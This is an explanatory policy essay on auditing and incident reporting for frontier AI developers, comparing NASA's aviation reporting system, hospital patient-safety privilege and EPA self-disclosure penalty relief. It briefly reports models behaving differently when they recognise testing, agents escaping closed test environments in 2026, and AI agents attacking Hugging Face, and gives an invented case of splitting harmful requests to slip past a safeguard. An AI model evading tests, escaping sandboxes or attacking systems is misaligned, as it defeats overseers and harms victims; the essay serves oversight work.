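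The cost estimates are very uncertain, but cost is unlikely to stop a large developer from getting audited. A level 1 audit would cost about as much as one day of OpenAI's search through its past test and training runs. The shortage of auditors is a bigger problem, since probably only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on assessing frontier AI for outside organisations when the paper appeared.

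The company's board and relevant executives would receive the full report, and regulators would too "in some cases". Other employees and government bodies could see a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

Sending the full report to a regulator brings back the company's fear of punishment. An audit finding that managers ignored the 58% score would be at least as useful to a prosecutor as a confession in an incident report, and nothing in the proposal bars its use as evidence against the company. The proposed safe harbor would protect auditors and researchers acting in good faith, but not the company. A favourable audit, however, could help a company show in court that it had been careful. Audits are therefore most attractive to companies that expect to pass them, and under a voluntary system the others can decline.

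### Audit promises and audit duties

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to oversee them, an assessment by an outside party, and an independent board committee to receive reports from both the team and the outside party, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

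The accord is not binding. Its key sentence begins "we believe each company should". A former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies criticises this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official would have used "will" or "shall", because nobody can prove that a company has broken a commitment that only states a belief.

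The companies can choose their own auditor, who doesn't need a government licence. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes this flexibility as a strength and suggests that the FTC might punish companies that break their public promises. The original wording would make such a case hard to bring.

The commitments became more specific on 3 December, when the companies met administration officials. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but the reported terms set no assurance level, so a company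 could comply by hiring a firm for a few weeks of black-box testing.

Illinois's new law goes further and will require the developers it covers to use an outside auditor from 2028. Congress could suspend this requirement before it takes effect. A draft federal bill released in June, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The bill would also require independent checks on developers and let CAISI oversee the auditors, so companies might still be audited. But politicians in both parties have criticised the draft, and Congress had little time left to pass it.

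### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period, with access like an employee's. Apollo argues that this is better than testing a finished model because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, many depend on the company's own procedures, and models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. These are good reasons, though Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

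Anthropic pledged in September to let such evaluators in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. In October it also gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encouraged staff to speak to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

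On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, which has less demanding terms.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is probably right if the six have to read everything. They could achieve more by checking particular claims, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded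 Evaluations* (2026) recommends. For example, if a developer claims that it monitors every agent its staff use, the six could disprove the claim by finding one unmonitored agent.

Embedding evaluators also helps when some employees notice a problem but the people responsible for acting on it or reporting it don't understand it, as happened at Cruise and OpenAI. Better incident reporting can't solve this, because a manager still has to decide that the problem qualifies as an incident. An evaluator who hears about it in the office doesn't have to wait for that decision.

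### Giving each recipient only what it needs

Tiered disclosure gives each recipient only the details it can use, whereas companies often treat disclosure as a choice between telling everyone and telling nobody. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, propose a tiered scheme in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Only governments would receive information about how a company builds its models. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information of their own. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who held a workshop with 22 experts, also recommend tiered disclosure in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

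For the invented hacking test, the tiers might show that the developer's safeguard blocked 95% of harmful requests, but only 60% when an attacker split a request into harmless-looking pieces.

| Recipient | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | All the results, the prompting method, the safeguard's design and access to the model | Repeat the test and try to beat the 58% score |
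| Cybersecurity agency | The 58% score and the kinds of network the model broke into | Warn the operators of similar networks |
| Developers that share their own results | The scores, the block rates and the fact that splitting requests works | Check their own safeguards for the same weakness |
| Independent experts | The same, plus a description of the tasks | Judge whether the test measures what the company claims |
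| The public | Both scores, both block rates and a general account of the method | Compare the model with others |

The public learns that some attacks get through 40% of the time, but not how to carry them out. Competitors learn about the weakness but not the prompting method, which is the company's most valuable trade secret. The company still has to tell its customers something embarrassing.

Some information could belong in two tiers. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for making a model safer can also reveal how the company trains it. Similarly, other developers could use the prompting method to find dangers in their own models or to improve their products. If the company alone decides which details are too sensitive to share, it will probably withhold most of them. An auditor who has seen everything could review those decisions.

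### Can an invited inspector be independent?

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard that Accenture doesn't meet.

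Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Even an auditor with a fixed fee may hope that a friendly report will lead to more work. Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they would have to cover the harm and so want an accurate estimate of the risk. An industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could also pay. But there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of them yet.

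There is somewhat better evidence for the smaller change of making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Financial auditing also commonly limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, usually to 10% or 15%. That would be difficult in AI because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with five equal clients and no other work would get 20% of its income from each.

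A developer can also end voluntary access when the results become uncomfortable, so an evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to soften its report on the current one. The obvious remedy is a legal duty like the one in Illinois. Governments could also refuse to buy AI from companies that have not had an audit, though this would do little to a developer that doesn't sell to governments. Auditors can treat an unjustified refusal as a bad sign and say so in their reports, as financial auditing standards already provide. None of these remedies has much of a record with frontier AI. The nearest precedent is the voluntary pledges that AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that officials knew pledges would not be enough, so Biden followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked.

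The third worry is that the company will influence what the evaluator publishes. The remedy is already in use. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports and can request cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can publicly describe the kind of material it removed and say whether it thinks the cut was justified. It did something similar earlier, when it read the full version of Anthropic's sabotage report and commented on whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable.

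These terms apply only to METR, the sole evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. A reader who sees a favourable review from this tier can't tell whether Anthropic blocked a worse one.

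## Aviation and hospital reports sent to bodies that do not punish

The government institutes that test AI models are only a few years old, but since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, an independent agency that cannot punish them. American hospitals have had a different arrangement since 2005, which keeps their analyses of medical errors away from patients' lawyers.

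### Why pilots did not trust the regulator

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport in cloud, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots. Finlayson and Ims (1983), in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, add that United also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and airlines, but that there was no accepted way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

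The FAA began collecting such reports itself in May 1975. Its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) acknowledged that people kept incidents quiet because they feared enforcement. The agency promised to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any one of them reported it within five days. The waiver excluded accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The form also had a box for requesting anonymity "to the extent permitted by law".

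Pilots and controllers remained wary and reported little. For the same reason, pilots had shown little interest in an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near collisions in the air. They did not believe the agency's promise of immunity.

The 1975 waiver was in one respect more generous than today's, because one person's report protected everyone involved. This suggests that who received the reports mattered more than how generous the waiver was. But the comparison is imperfect, because the FAA ran the scheme alone for less than a year and its promise of anonymity was weak.

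The FAA then asked NASA to take over as an "honest broker", as NASA's *ASRS* puts it. NASA had no power over pilots, and it wanted the reports for its research on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, largely with FAA money. An advisory committee of pilots, controllers, manufacturers and others helped oversee the system, and some committee members regularly checked that NASA was keeping names secret.

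### From a report to an alert

Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart on 1 March and descends 800 feet too low, but hits nothing. She fills in NASA's form online. A strip at the top holds her name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened.

Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. NASA refers reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. It leaves the names in these referrals. The pilot's report describes neither a crime nor an accident, so NASA does not pass on her name.

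If the analysts think the chart is dangerous, they remove the identifying details and send an alert to whoever can correct it. NASA cannot order a correction. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an alert in 2023 led an FAA office to arrange to have charts with conflicting information about a holding pattern corrected. Another alert led Los Angeles airport to plan a larger painted X on a piece of pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway.

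An analyst may phone the pilot to ask why she misread the chart. NASA then returns the strip to her as a dated receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify her or the people she mentioned, and destroys the original report. If the analysts chose her report for full analysis, an anonymous version goes into a public database. It may also appear in NASA's monthly newsletter, where other pilots can learn from the mistake.

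NASA has received more than 2.3 million safety reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, slightly more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts.

### What a pilot gets for reporting

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. The FAA will not seek reports from NASA, and it cannot use them, or information derived from them, in an enforcement action unless they concern a crime or an accident. The FAA also states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

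The second protection is penalty relief, for cases where the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. The agency may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets all of these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
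- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

In the example, the pilot has until 11 March to file her report. If the FAA identifies her from radar data a month later, she can produce the stamped strip and keep flying. If she had descended on purpose, she would lose the penalty relief, but the FAA still could not use her report against her unless the act was a crime. If she had hit a radio mast, she would lose both protections, and NASA would send her report to the crash investigators with her name on it.

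A report therefore works a little like insurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 and that the FAA has a 10% chance of discovering the mistake. By spending half an hour on the form, she saves $2,000 on average. In the earlier comparison of R with qC, the system makes R very small and also rewards reporting, because a pilot who has reported loses less if the FAA finds out anyway. A company that files an incident report in California gets no such reward.

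### Does it make flying safer?

The best evidence for these reporting systems is that people fix particular hazards after pilots report them. In its system's first quarter, NASA received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the alerts. They didn't always fix the problem when they responded, but without the reports, many of these problems might have been known only to the crews who noticed them.

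The advisory committee evaluated the whole system in 1982. It judged 97.7% of a sample of 353 reports clearly relevant to safety. It also surveyed people who received the system's publications, and the overwhelming majority said they couldn't get the information elsewhere and had used it, for instance in training. Finlayson and Ims found this evidence persuasive. However, the committee represented groups that had helped build the system, and a reader survey doesn't measure how many crashes the publications prevent.

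NASA also credits the reports with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities at critical stages of a flight, and to collision-warning equipment. These claims are plausible, but others contributed too, and flying has become safer for many other reasons, including better aircraft. NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

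The number of reports is an even worse measure of safety. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The number probably fell because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, not because pilots became more careful.

A similar problem appears in the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a foundation that runs a reporting scheme for charter airlines. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that safety might have improved, winter weather might have inflated the earlier figures, or fewer people might be taking part.

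Voluntary reports are also not a representative sample, as NASA warns. Pilots have the most reason to report mistakes the FAA is likely to discover, so these are probably overrepresented in the database. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* adds that the agency does not verify the reports. Forty reports about one chart are a good reason to examine it, but they can't show what share of pilots misread it.

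NASA may also be overlooking some of the hazards reported to it. Linda Connell, who then directed the system, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997. Staff read every report but fully processed only about 20%. The system produced roughly one alert for every 11 reports in its first quarter, compared with one for every 250 in February 2026. Airports and airlines may have already fixed the obvious hazards, or the newer reports may be more repetitive. Ten analysts may also notice less when they have far more to read.

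There is good evidence that the system finds hazards and that aviation workers trust it, but nobody knows how many lives it has saved.

### A privilege for hospitals

Hospitals began copying aviation's reporting systems in the years before the 2005 law. The Health Care Blog (2009) called this a mistake. One difference is that plane crashes are reported on television, so aviation needs no special system to learn about them, whereas a patient can die from a medical error without anyone outside the ward noticing. A hospital system therefore has to collect reports of harm as well as near misses, and people who are harmed may sue.

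Congress responded to that fear with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the act, a hospital collects reports and analyses in an internal "patient safety evaluation system" and sends them to a patient safety organization, an outside body it chooses from those the federal health department has checked and listed. The organization compares problems across many hospitals and sends back advice. Federal rules generally exclude bodies that license or regulate hospitals from the list.

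The material that a hospital prepares for this purpose is legally privileged, so patients' lawyers, state agencies and disciplinary boards can't demand it or use it as evidence. The exceptions are narrow and include one for criminal cases in which a judge has first examined the material in private. The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or other original records, or anything that the hospital collects or keeps separately.

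Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug because two vials look alike. The patient's lawyer can obtain the chart, which records the dose, and question the nurse under oath. But she can't obtain the hospital's analysis, which concludes that staff had nearly confused the same vials twice before and that a manager had postponed buying different ones. She could still prove the earlier near misses from emails or witnesses, but she would have to know to look for them.

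The hospital privilege disadvantages the patient more than aviation's rules would, because it still applies when the patient has died, whereas NASA's system withdraws its protection when there is an accident. But the privilege also lets the hospital record that the manager was at fault without producing evidence for a case against itself.

A 2019 report by the health department's inspector general, *Patient Safety Organizations: Hospital Participation, Value, and Challenges*, found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with one of these organizations. Among those that did, 97% found the relationship valuable, half of them very valuable, and 80% said that feedback had helped to prevent further harm. These figures are the opinions of hospitals that chose to take part, not measurements of patients' outcomes. A sizeable share of hospitals, 41%, did not take part even though the legal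 privilege is free. Some hospitals thought the work duplicated what they already did, and uncertainty about the legal protection was also a problem.

That uncertainty came largely from the courts. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who had died after spinal surgery wanted a nurse's incident report that the hospital had put in its protected system. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover information that state law required the hospital to record. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court softened that rule. It held that judges have no need to search the protected system of a hospital that has met its state reporting duties, though they may look there for the missing information if it hasn't.

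Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). Florida voters had amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". The court held that the federal privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required, and that the federal act did not override the amendment. The US Supreme Court declined to review either this ruling or the 2014 Kentucky ruling.

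The courts had a fair point, because otherwise a hospital could hide a compulsory record by filing it in the right cabinet. But a nurse writing a report often can't tell whether a judge will later call it a state record or a privileged analysis, and she will write more cautiously if she isn't sure. (Companies face a similar difficulty when they claim privilege over investigations of cyberattacks.)

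### Two different fears

| | Aviation | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Mainly individuals, such as pilots | Mainly institutions |
| What they fear | A fine or suspension from the regulator | A lawsuit by a patient |
| Who receives the report | NASA | An outside organization that the hospital chooses |
| Main protection | Removal of names, a use limit and penalty relief | Legal privilege and confidentiality |
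| What stays outside | Accidents, crimes and, for penalty relief, deliberate acts | Medical records, other original records and, in some courts, records that state law requires |
| What others learn | Anyone can search anonymous reports | Mostly the participating hospitals |

Neither arrangement would fully reassure an AI developer. Copying NASA's system would address fines but do little about private lawsuits. Copying the hospital law would keep the developer's own analysis out of court, but a regulator could still fine the developer using logs and testimony.

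The hospital law offers a useful way to divide a report. After an AI agent breaks into another company, the logs, the security alerts and the times at which staff responded would remain available to victims and regulators, but the developer's later analysis of why its staff misunderstood the alerts would be privileged. Given the Kentucky and Florida rulings, a sensible statute would also state that the privilege does not cover anything a developer must report under another law.

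This would have protected the most useful parts of a document like OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack if the company had sent them to a listed body. But the public would probably not have read those parts, and other developers would have learned only what the body passed on.

### Hiding among a handful of companies

Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because thousands of others could have made the same mistake. Anonymity is harder to provide for frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. If five developers used a reporting system, a random guess would identify the source of a report one time in five. The model's abilities, the design of the test or the identity of the victim would often reveal the source, and deleting those details might leave the report too vague to be useful.

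Finlayson and Ims found a milder version of this problem when they studied a NASA-style system for nuclear power. The United States then had 75 operating nuclear plants, and the same operators worked at the same sites every day, so readers could easily work out which plant a report came from, and then perhaps who wrote it. The nuclear regulator also normally punished companies, not individual workers, so waiving a worker's penalty would have given workers little reason to report.

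They also suggested removing the names of plants and their owners and giving the companies some immunity. A plant could earn limited waivers based on how actively its staff took part. This would give managers a reason to encourage reports, but it could also lead them to encourage many trivial ones.

There are far fewer AI companies than there were nuclear plants, so keeping the source of a report secret can't protect a developer much. A developer would need penalty relief and a firm limit on how its reports could be used, both of which still held after everyone had guessed its name. The FAA could make a credible promise to pilots because it was the agency they feared, but no single body can make promises for all the authorities and plaintiffs that an AI developer fears.

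Anonymity could still work for warnings that describe a hazard without describing the event. In 2026 several developers' agents got out of tests that were supposed to be closed. Every developer could have been told to check whether its test machines could reach the internet, and given a list of the routes that agents had used, without anyone being named. Anonymity is easiest to keep when two or more companies have had the same problem, which is also when a warning is most useful.

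### Reports from employees

It is easier to keep an engineer at a large developer anonymous than to keep the developer itself anonymous. Any of the dozens of employees in Cruise's emergency chat channel could have told an outside body about the dragging. The company would have known that someone had reported it, but not necessarily who. A problem that only three people understood would be much harder to report anonymously.

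Reporting directly also avoids the edits a report goes through as it moves up an organisation. Finlayson and Ims criticised a nuclear industry scheme that sent reports through plant managers, because each reviewer would polish away the "abrasive edges of fact". Several people edited Cruise's crash report, and the final version omitted the most important fact.

However, AI engineers have no licence that a regulator could suspend, as the FAA can suspend a pilot's, and are more likely to worry about being fired or sued by their employer. The equivalent of NASA's waiver would therefore protect them from retaliation and from claims that their report disclosed company secrets. Federal trade secret law already protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to an official, but many near misses break no law.

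The company would also need some protection, because the receiver would often know which company the engineer worked for. If the receiver passed the report to an enforcement agency, the channel would become an ordinary whistleblower hotline. Hotlines are valuable, but companies don't usually encourage staff to use them every week. Aviation workers report so often partly because they can file a form without accusing anyone.

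Such a channel might have helped in the Hugging Face case. When the OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board in late May, it had seen roughly the equivalent of the United crew's near miss, and the attack in July was the equivalent of the accident. If someone on that team had told an outside receiver in May, the receiver could have warned other developers in June. It might also have phoned OpenAI with questions that made the company's leaders take the problem more seriously. But the team would first have had to recognise the message board as a hazard worth reporting, and a reporting form can give only limited help with that.

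Wei and Heim favour more than one reporting channel. They found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a penalty discourages the frank reports that learning requires. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of aviation worker, and AI could similarly have separate channels for developers' staff, the businesses that use their models, and the public. This would let employees report near misses without weakening companies' duty to report actual harm.

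### AI reporting hubs modelled on aviation

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is the most developed American proposal based partly on NASA's system. It asks Congress to create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST. NIST is a reasonable counterpart to NASA because it works with companies but does not punish them. It also houses CAISI's model testers, who should be able to understand the reports.

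Companies, researchers and members of the public could all report, and the hub would accept plausible hazards as well as actual harm. The form would ask for many details but require few of them. Reporters could reveal their names only to the hub's staff, and only government agencies could see sensitive details about AI systems. Those who let the hub share redacted versions of their reports could get earlier or fuller access to other reports. Croxton and colleagues also want employees to be protected from retaliation. They estimate that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. NASA's system cost about $1.5 million a year in the early 1980s, or roughly $290 per report.

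Early access to other companies' reports is a good incentive, because it gives a developer something useful without taking anything from victims. But the proposal lacks the two protections that matter most to pilots, a penalty waiver and a firm limit on how reports can be used. Hub staff "might share incidents" with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to minimise retribution against companies that report voluntarily. That wording leaves room for some retribution, which would concern a developer's lawyer, especially now that the trade commission has demanded safety records from OpenAI and Anthropic.

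Congress could fix this by barring the hub from passing on voluntary reports unless they involve crimes or serious harm, a limit like the one the FAA and NASA agreed to. The enforcement agencies could still investigate the same events using other evidence. But the hub might sometimes know about a company's careless conduct and be unable to tell the agency that could stop it.

A newer proposal, SAFE, covers AI agents and is backed by more than 120 organisations. TinyFish (2026), a company that builds such agents, compared it with NASA's system. SAFE lists nine categories of evidence that companies should preserve after an incident, including prompts, records of what the agent did, its permissions and any human approvals. Reports go to the alliance behind the proposal, not to an independent third party. Removing identities was only a design principle, the plan offered no safe harbor, and in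 August 2026 the alliance was still inviting comments.

Preserving this evidence would make investigations much better, and poor records have been a problem with AI incidents. But without any protection, it could make companies less willing to report, because a complete set of logs is the first thing a plaintiff would ask for. The alliance can't solve this alone, since a private group can't waive fines or keep documents out of court. NASA couldn't do those things either, but it had an agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend pilots.

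## Penalty relief for companies that report their own environmental violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unlike a private alliance, can waive fines, and since 1995 it has offered to do so for companies that report their own violations. This offer fits an AI developer's situation better than the pilots' waiver does, because a large company can break a technical rule without anyone at the company knowing. For example, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks to check its compliance at four plants in Texas, according to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000).

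A company that looks for its own violations can pay for the search and then face fines for what it finds. The Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico say the state would never have known about the emissions if Coors hadn't investigated them.

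### What EPA offers

An environmental fine usually has two parts. One recovers the economic benefit, which is whatever the company gained by breaking the law, such as the money it saved by not buying a filter. The other, which EPA calls the gravity-based part, is punishment for the seriousness of the violation. EPA waives all of the gravity-based part if a company meets EPA's nine conditions:

1. The company found the violation through an audit or another systematic check.
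2. It did so voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
3. It told EPA within 21 days of the discovery.
4. It came forward before the government or a plaintiff prompted it to.
5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any damage.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The violation was not one of a series.
8. The violation did not cause serious harm and was not likely to.
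9. The company cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets a 75% reduction. EPA also generally won't recommend prosecuting a company that qualifies, and it doesn't routinely ask for audit reports. Companies originally had 10 days to report a violation, but EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) extended the deadline to 21.

The company may still have to pay back its profit from the violation, since EPA keeps the discretion to collect it (EPA, 2021). Suppose two competing factories must each spend $5 million on water treatment. One spends the money on time, while the other puts off the spending for years and then reports its violation. If EPA let the second factory keep its savings, that factory would have an advantage over the competitor that obeyed the law. Other companies might also plan to break the law, keep the savings and report themselves just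 before an inspection.

The policy is only guidance for EPA staff, so a company can't go to court to enforce the penalty reduction. For many violations reported through EPA's online system, the agency acknowledges the report and says it will decide whether the company qualifies if it ever considers taking action, according to the National Law Review. A company can therefore report a violation without learning whether it qualifies.

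### Why a smaller fine need not weaken deterrence

If a violation carries a $10 million fine and EPA has a 20% chance of discovering it, the expected fine is $2 million. If EPA charges $2 million to any company that comes forward, a company deciding whether to obey the law faces the same expected cost as before. It will still spend $1.5 million on compliance to avoid a $2 million fine. In the earlier comparison, this lowers R until it equals qC. A fine of $1.9 million would give the company a small reason to report.

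*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identified two benefits of reducing penalties for violators who report themselves. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to detect them, and the violators face less risk because they accept a certain punishment in place of an uncertain one. A company that couldn't easily survive a $10 million fine may prefer to pay $2 million for certain than risk the larger fine.

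The regulator probably saves less than it appears to. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that it must keep its inspectors even if every violator confesses, because without them companies would no longer risk being caught if they stayed silent. Some companies will also have nothing to confess because they never checked for violations.

Kaplow and Shavell assumed that companies know what they have done, while Pfaff and Sanchirico considered companies that have to investigate to find out, and whose investigations make it easier for a regulator to catch them. An audit produces documents that a court can demand, and employees who learn of a problem may report it.

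Suppose a factory has a hidden leak that does $4 million of harm and would cost $3 million to repair. (The figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of any repair EPA might order later.) EPA has a 20% chance of finding the leak if the company never audits, but a 40% chance if an audit has produced memos about it. The fine is $10 million.

A company that never looks for violations expects to pay $2 million. A company that audits itself must either pay $3 million for the repair or expect to pay $4 million in fines, so it makes the repair. Even before the cost of the audit, it is $1 million worse off than if it had not looked. The public is better off with the audit, because $3 million of repairs prevents $4 million of harm.

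Waiving the whole fine would not change the company's decision, since it would still have to pay for the repair. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making ignorance more expensive. EPA could raise the fine to $20 million for leaks it finds on its own and charge $4 million for those that companies disclose. Staying ignorant would then cost the company an expected $4 million, while auditing and repairing the leak would cost $3 million plus the price of the audit. The company would pay for any audit that cost less than $1 million, which is what the public would want.

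They also suggest a way to reward audits without requiring disclosure. A regulator could set a lower fine when the company's own documents helped reveal the violation, because those documents are evidence that the company had investigated. In their example, the chance of detection is 30% for companies that investigate and 15% for those that don't. Company documents help reveal the violation in 70% of detections in the first group and 20% in the second. If the harm is $3 million, a fine of $4 million with such documents and $24 million without them gives both groups an expected fine of $3 million, so investigating no longer increases a company's expected fine. (The paper gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the expected fines are equal to the harm only if it is four-thirds.)

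This idea is clever but would be hard to defend in public, because the regulator would reduce the penalty for a company whose files proved it knew about the problem, whether or not it had fixed it. EPA rewards only companies that both disclose and fix their violations, which is much easier to explain.

### What companies have disclosed

Relief from fines is worth little to the public if companies use it only for trivial violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared EPA's records of 137 cases under the policy from 1994 to 1999, which covered about 3,400 violations, with the cases that EPA brought in the usual way during the same years.

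| | Audit policy | EPA's administrative cases | EPA's civil court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 137 | 17,338 | 1,053 |
| Share of violations that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 92% | 18% | 4% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

More than half of the disclosed violations were failures to notify authorities about hazardous materials under one section of one law. The telephone company GTE, for example, had not told local officials about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites, which accounted for 511 violations. The duty to report the batteries had a purpose, since firefighters would want to know about them. But very few companies disclosed that they had polluted anything.

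Disclosed violations had lower average fines than EPA's administrative cases under almost every law with enough cases to compare, so the difference in fines was not due only to the mix of laws involved.

The way EPA divides the fine could explain much of this pattern. Let x be the gravity-based share of the fine and p the chance that EPA will find the violation by itself. A company that reports pays only the remaining share, 1 − x, while one that stays silent expects to pay p times the whole fine. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

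x > 1 − p.

With a 20% chance of detection, a company saves money on average by reporting only if more than 80% of its fine is gravity-based, the part that EPA waives. GTE had saved $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and EPA waived $2.38 million, or 98% of its fine. It had reason to report even if the chance of detection was only 3%. A factory that saved $5 million by not treating its waste and faces a $10 million fine is in a different position. Reporting would cost it $5 million, while staying silent would cost an expected $2 million, so it stays silent. Making companies repay what they saved is fair to competitors, but it makes the policy least attractive to the companies that gained the most.

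Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation properly because EPA's records rarely split the fine into its two parts. In five of the seven other cases where they knew the split, the economic benefit made up 2% or less of the fine.

The researchers offer other explanations. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find in an audit. Private plaintiffs can more easily sue over a disclosed emission than over a missing form, and EPA's penalty reduction doesn't protect the company from those lawsuits. Some companies may even have disclosed minor violations to distract EPA from worse ones, although the researchers call this speculation.

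The comparison has limits. EPA's own cases reflect what its inspectors chose to look for, so they don't perfectly represent all the violations companies committed. Nobody knows how many companies audited themselves, fixed what they found and told no one. If many did, the policy's record understates how useful self-auditing was.

According to the National Law Review, the total since 1995 has grown to more than 10,000 organisations disclosing violations at nearly 28,000 facilities. About 55% of the violations fell under the same chemical-reporting law that GTE broke, compared with 72% in the 1990s. This suggests a somewhat wider range of disclosures, but the figures don't show how serious the violations of other laws were.

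### Do inspections make companies confess?

*Turning Themselves In*, by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined why some facilities used the audit policy and others didn't. They built a dataset to compare disclosure with enforcement activity, state laws, community pressure and organisational characteristics. Facilities were more likely to disclose if EPA had recently inspected them, taken action against them or selected them for closer scrutiny under a narrow initiative. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

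This fits the arithmetic above, since an inspection probably raises a company's estimate of p. But inspectors don't choose facilities at random. If they visit the ones with the most problems, those facilities would have more to disclose even if the visit didn't make them more willing to disclose it.

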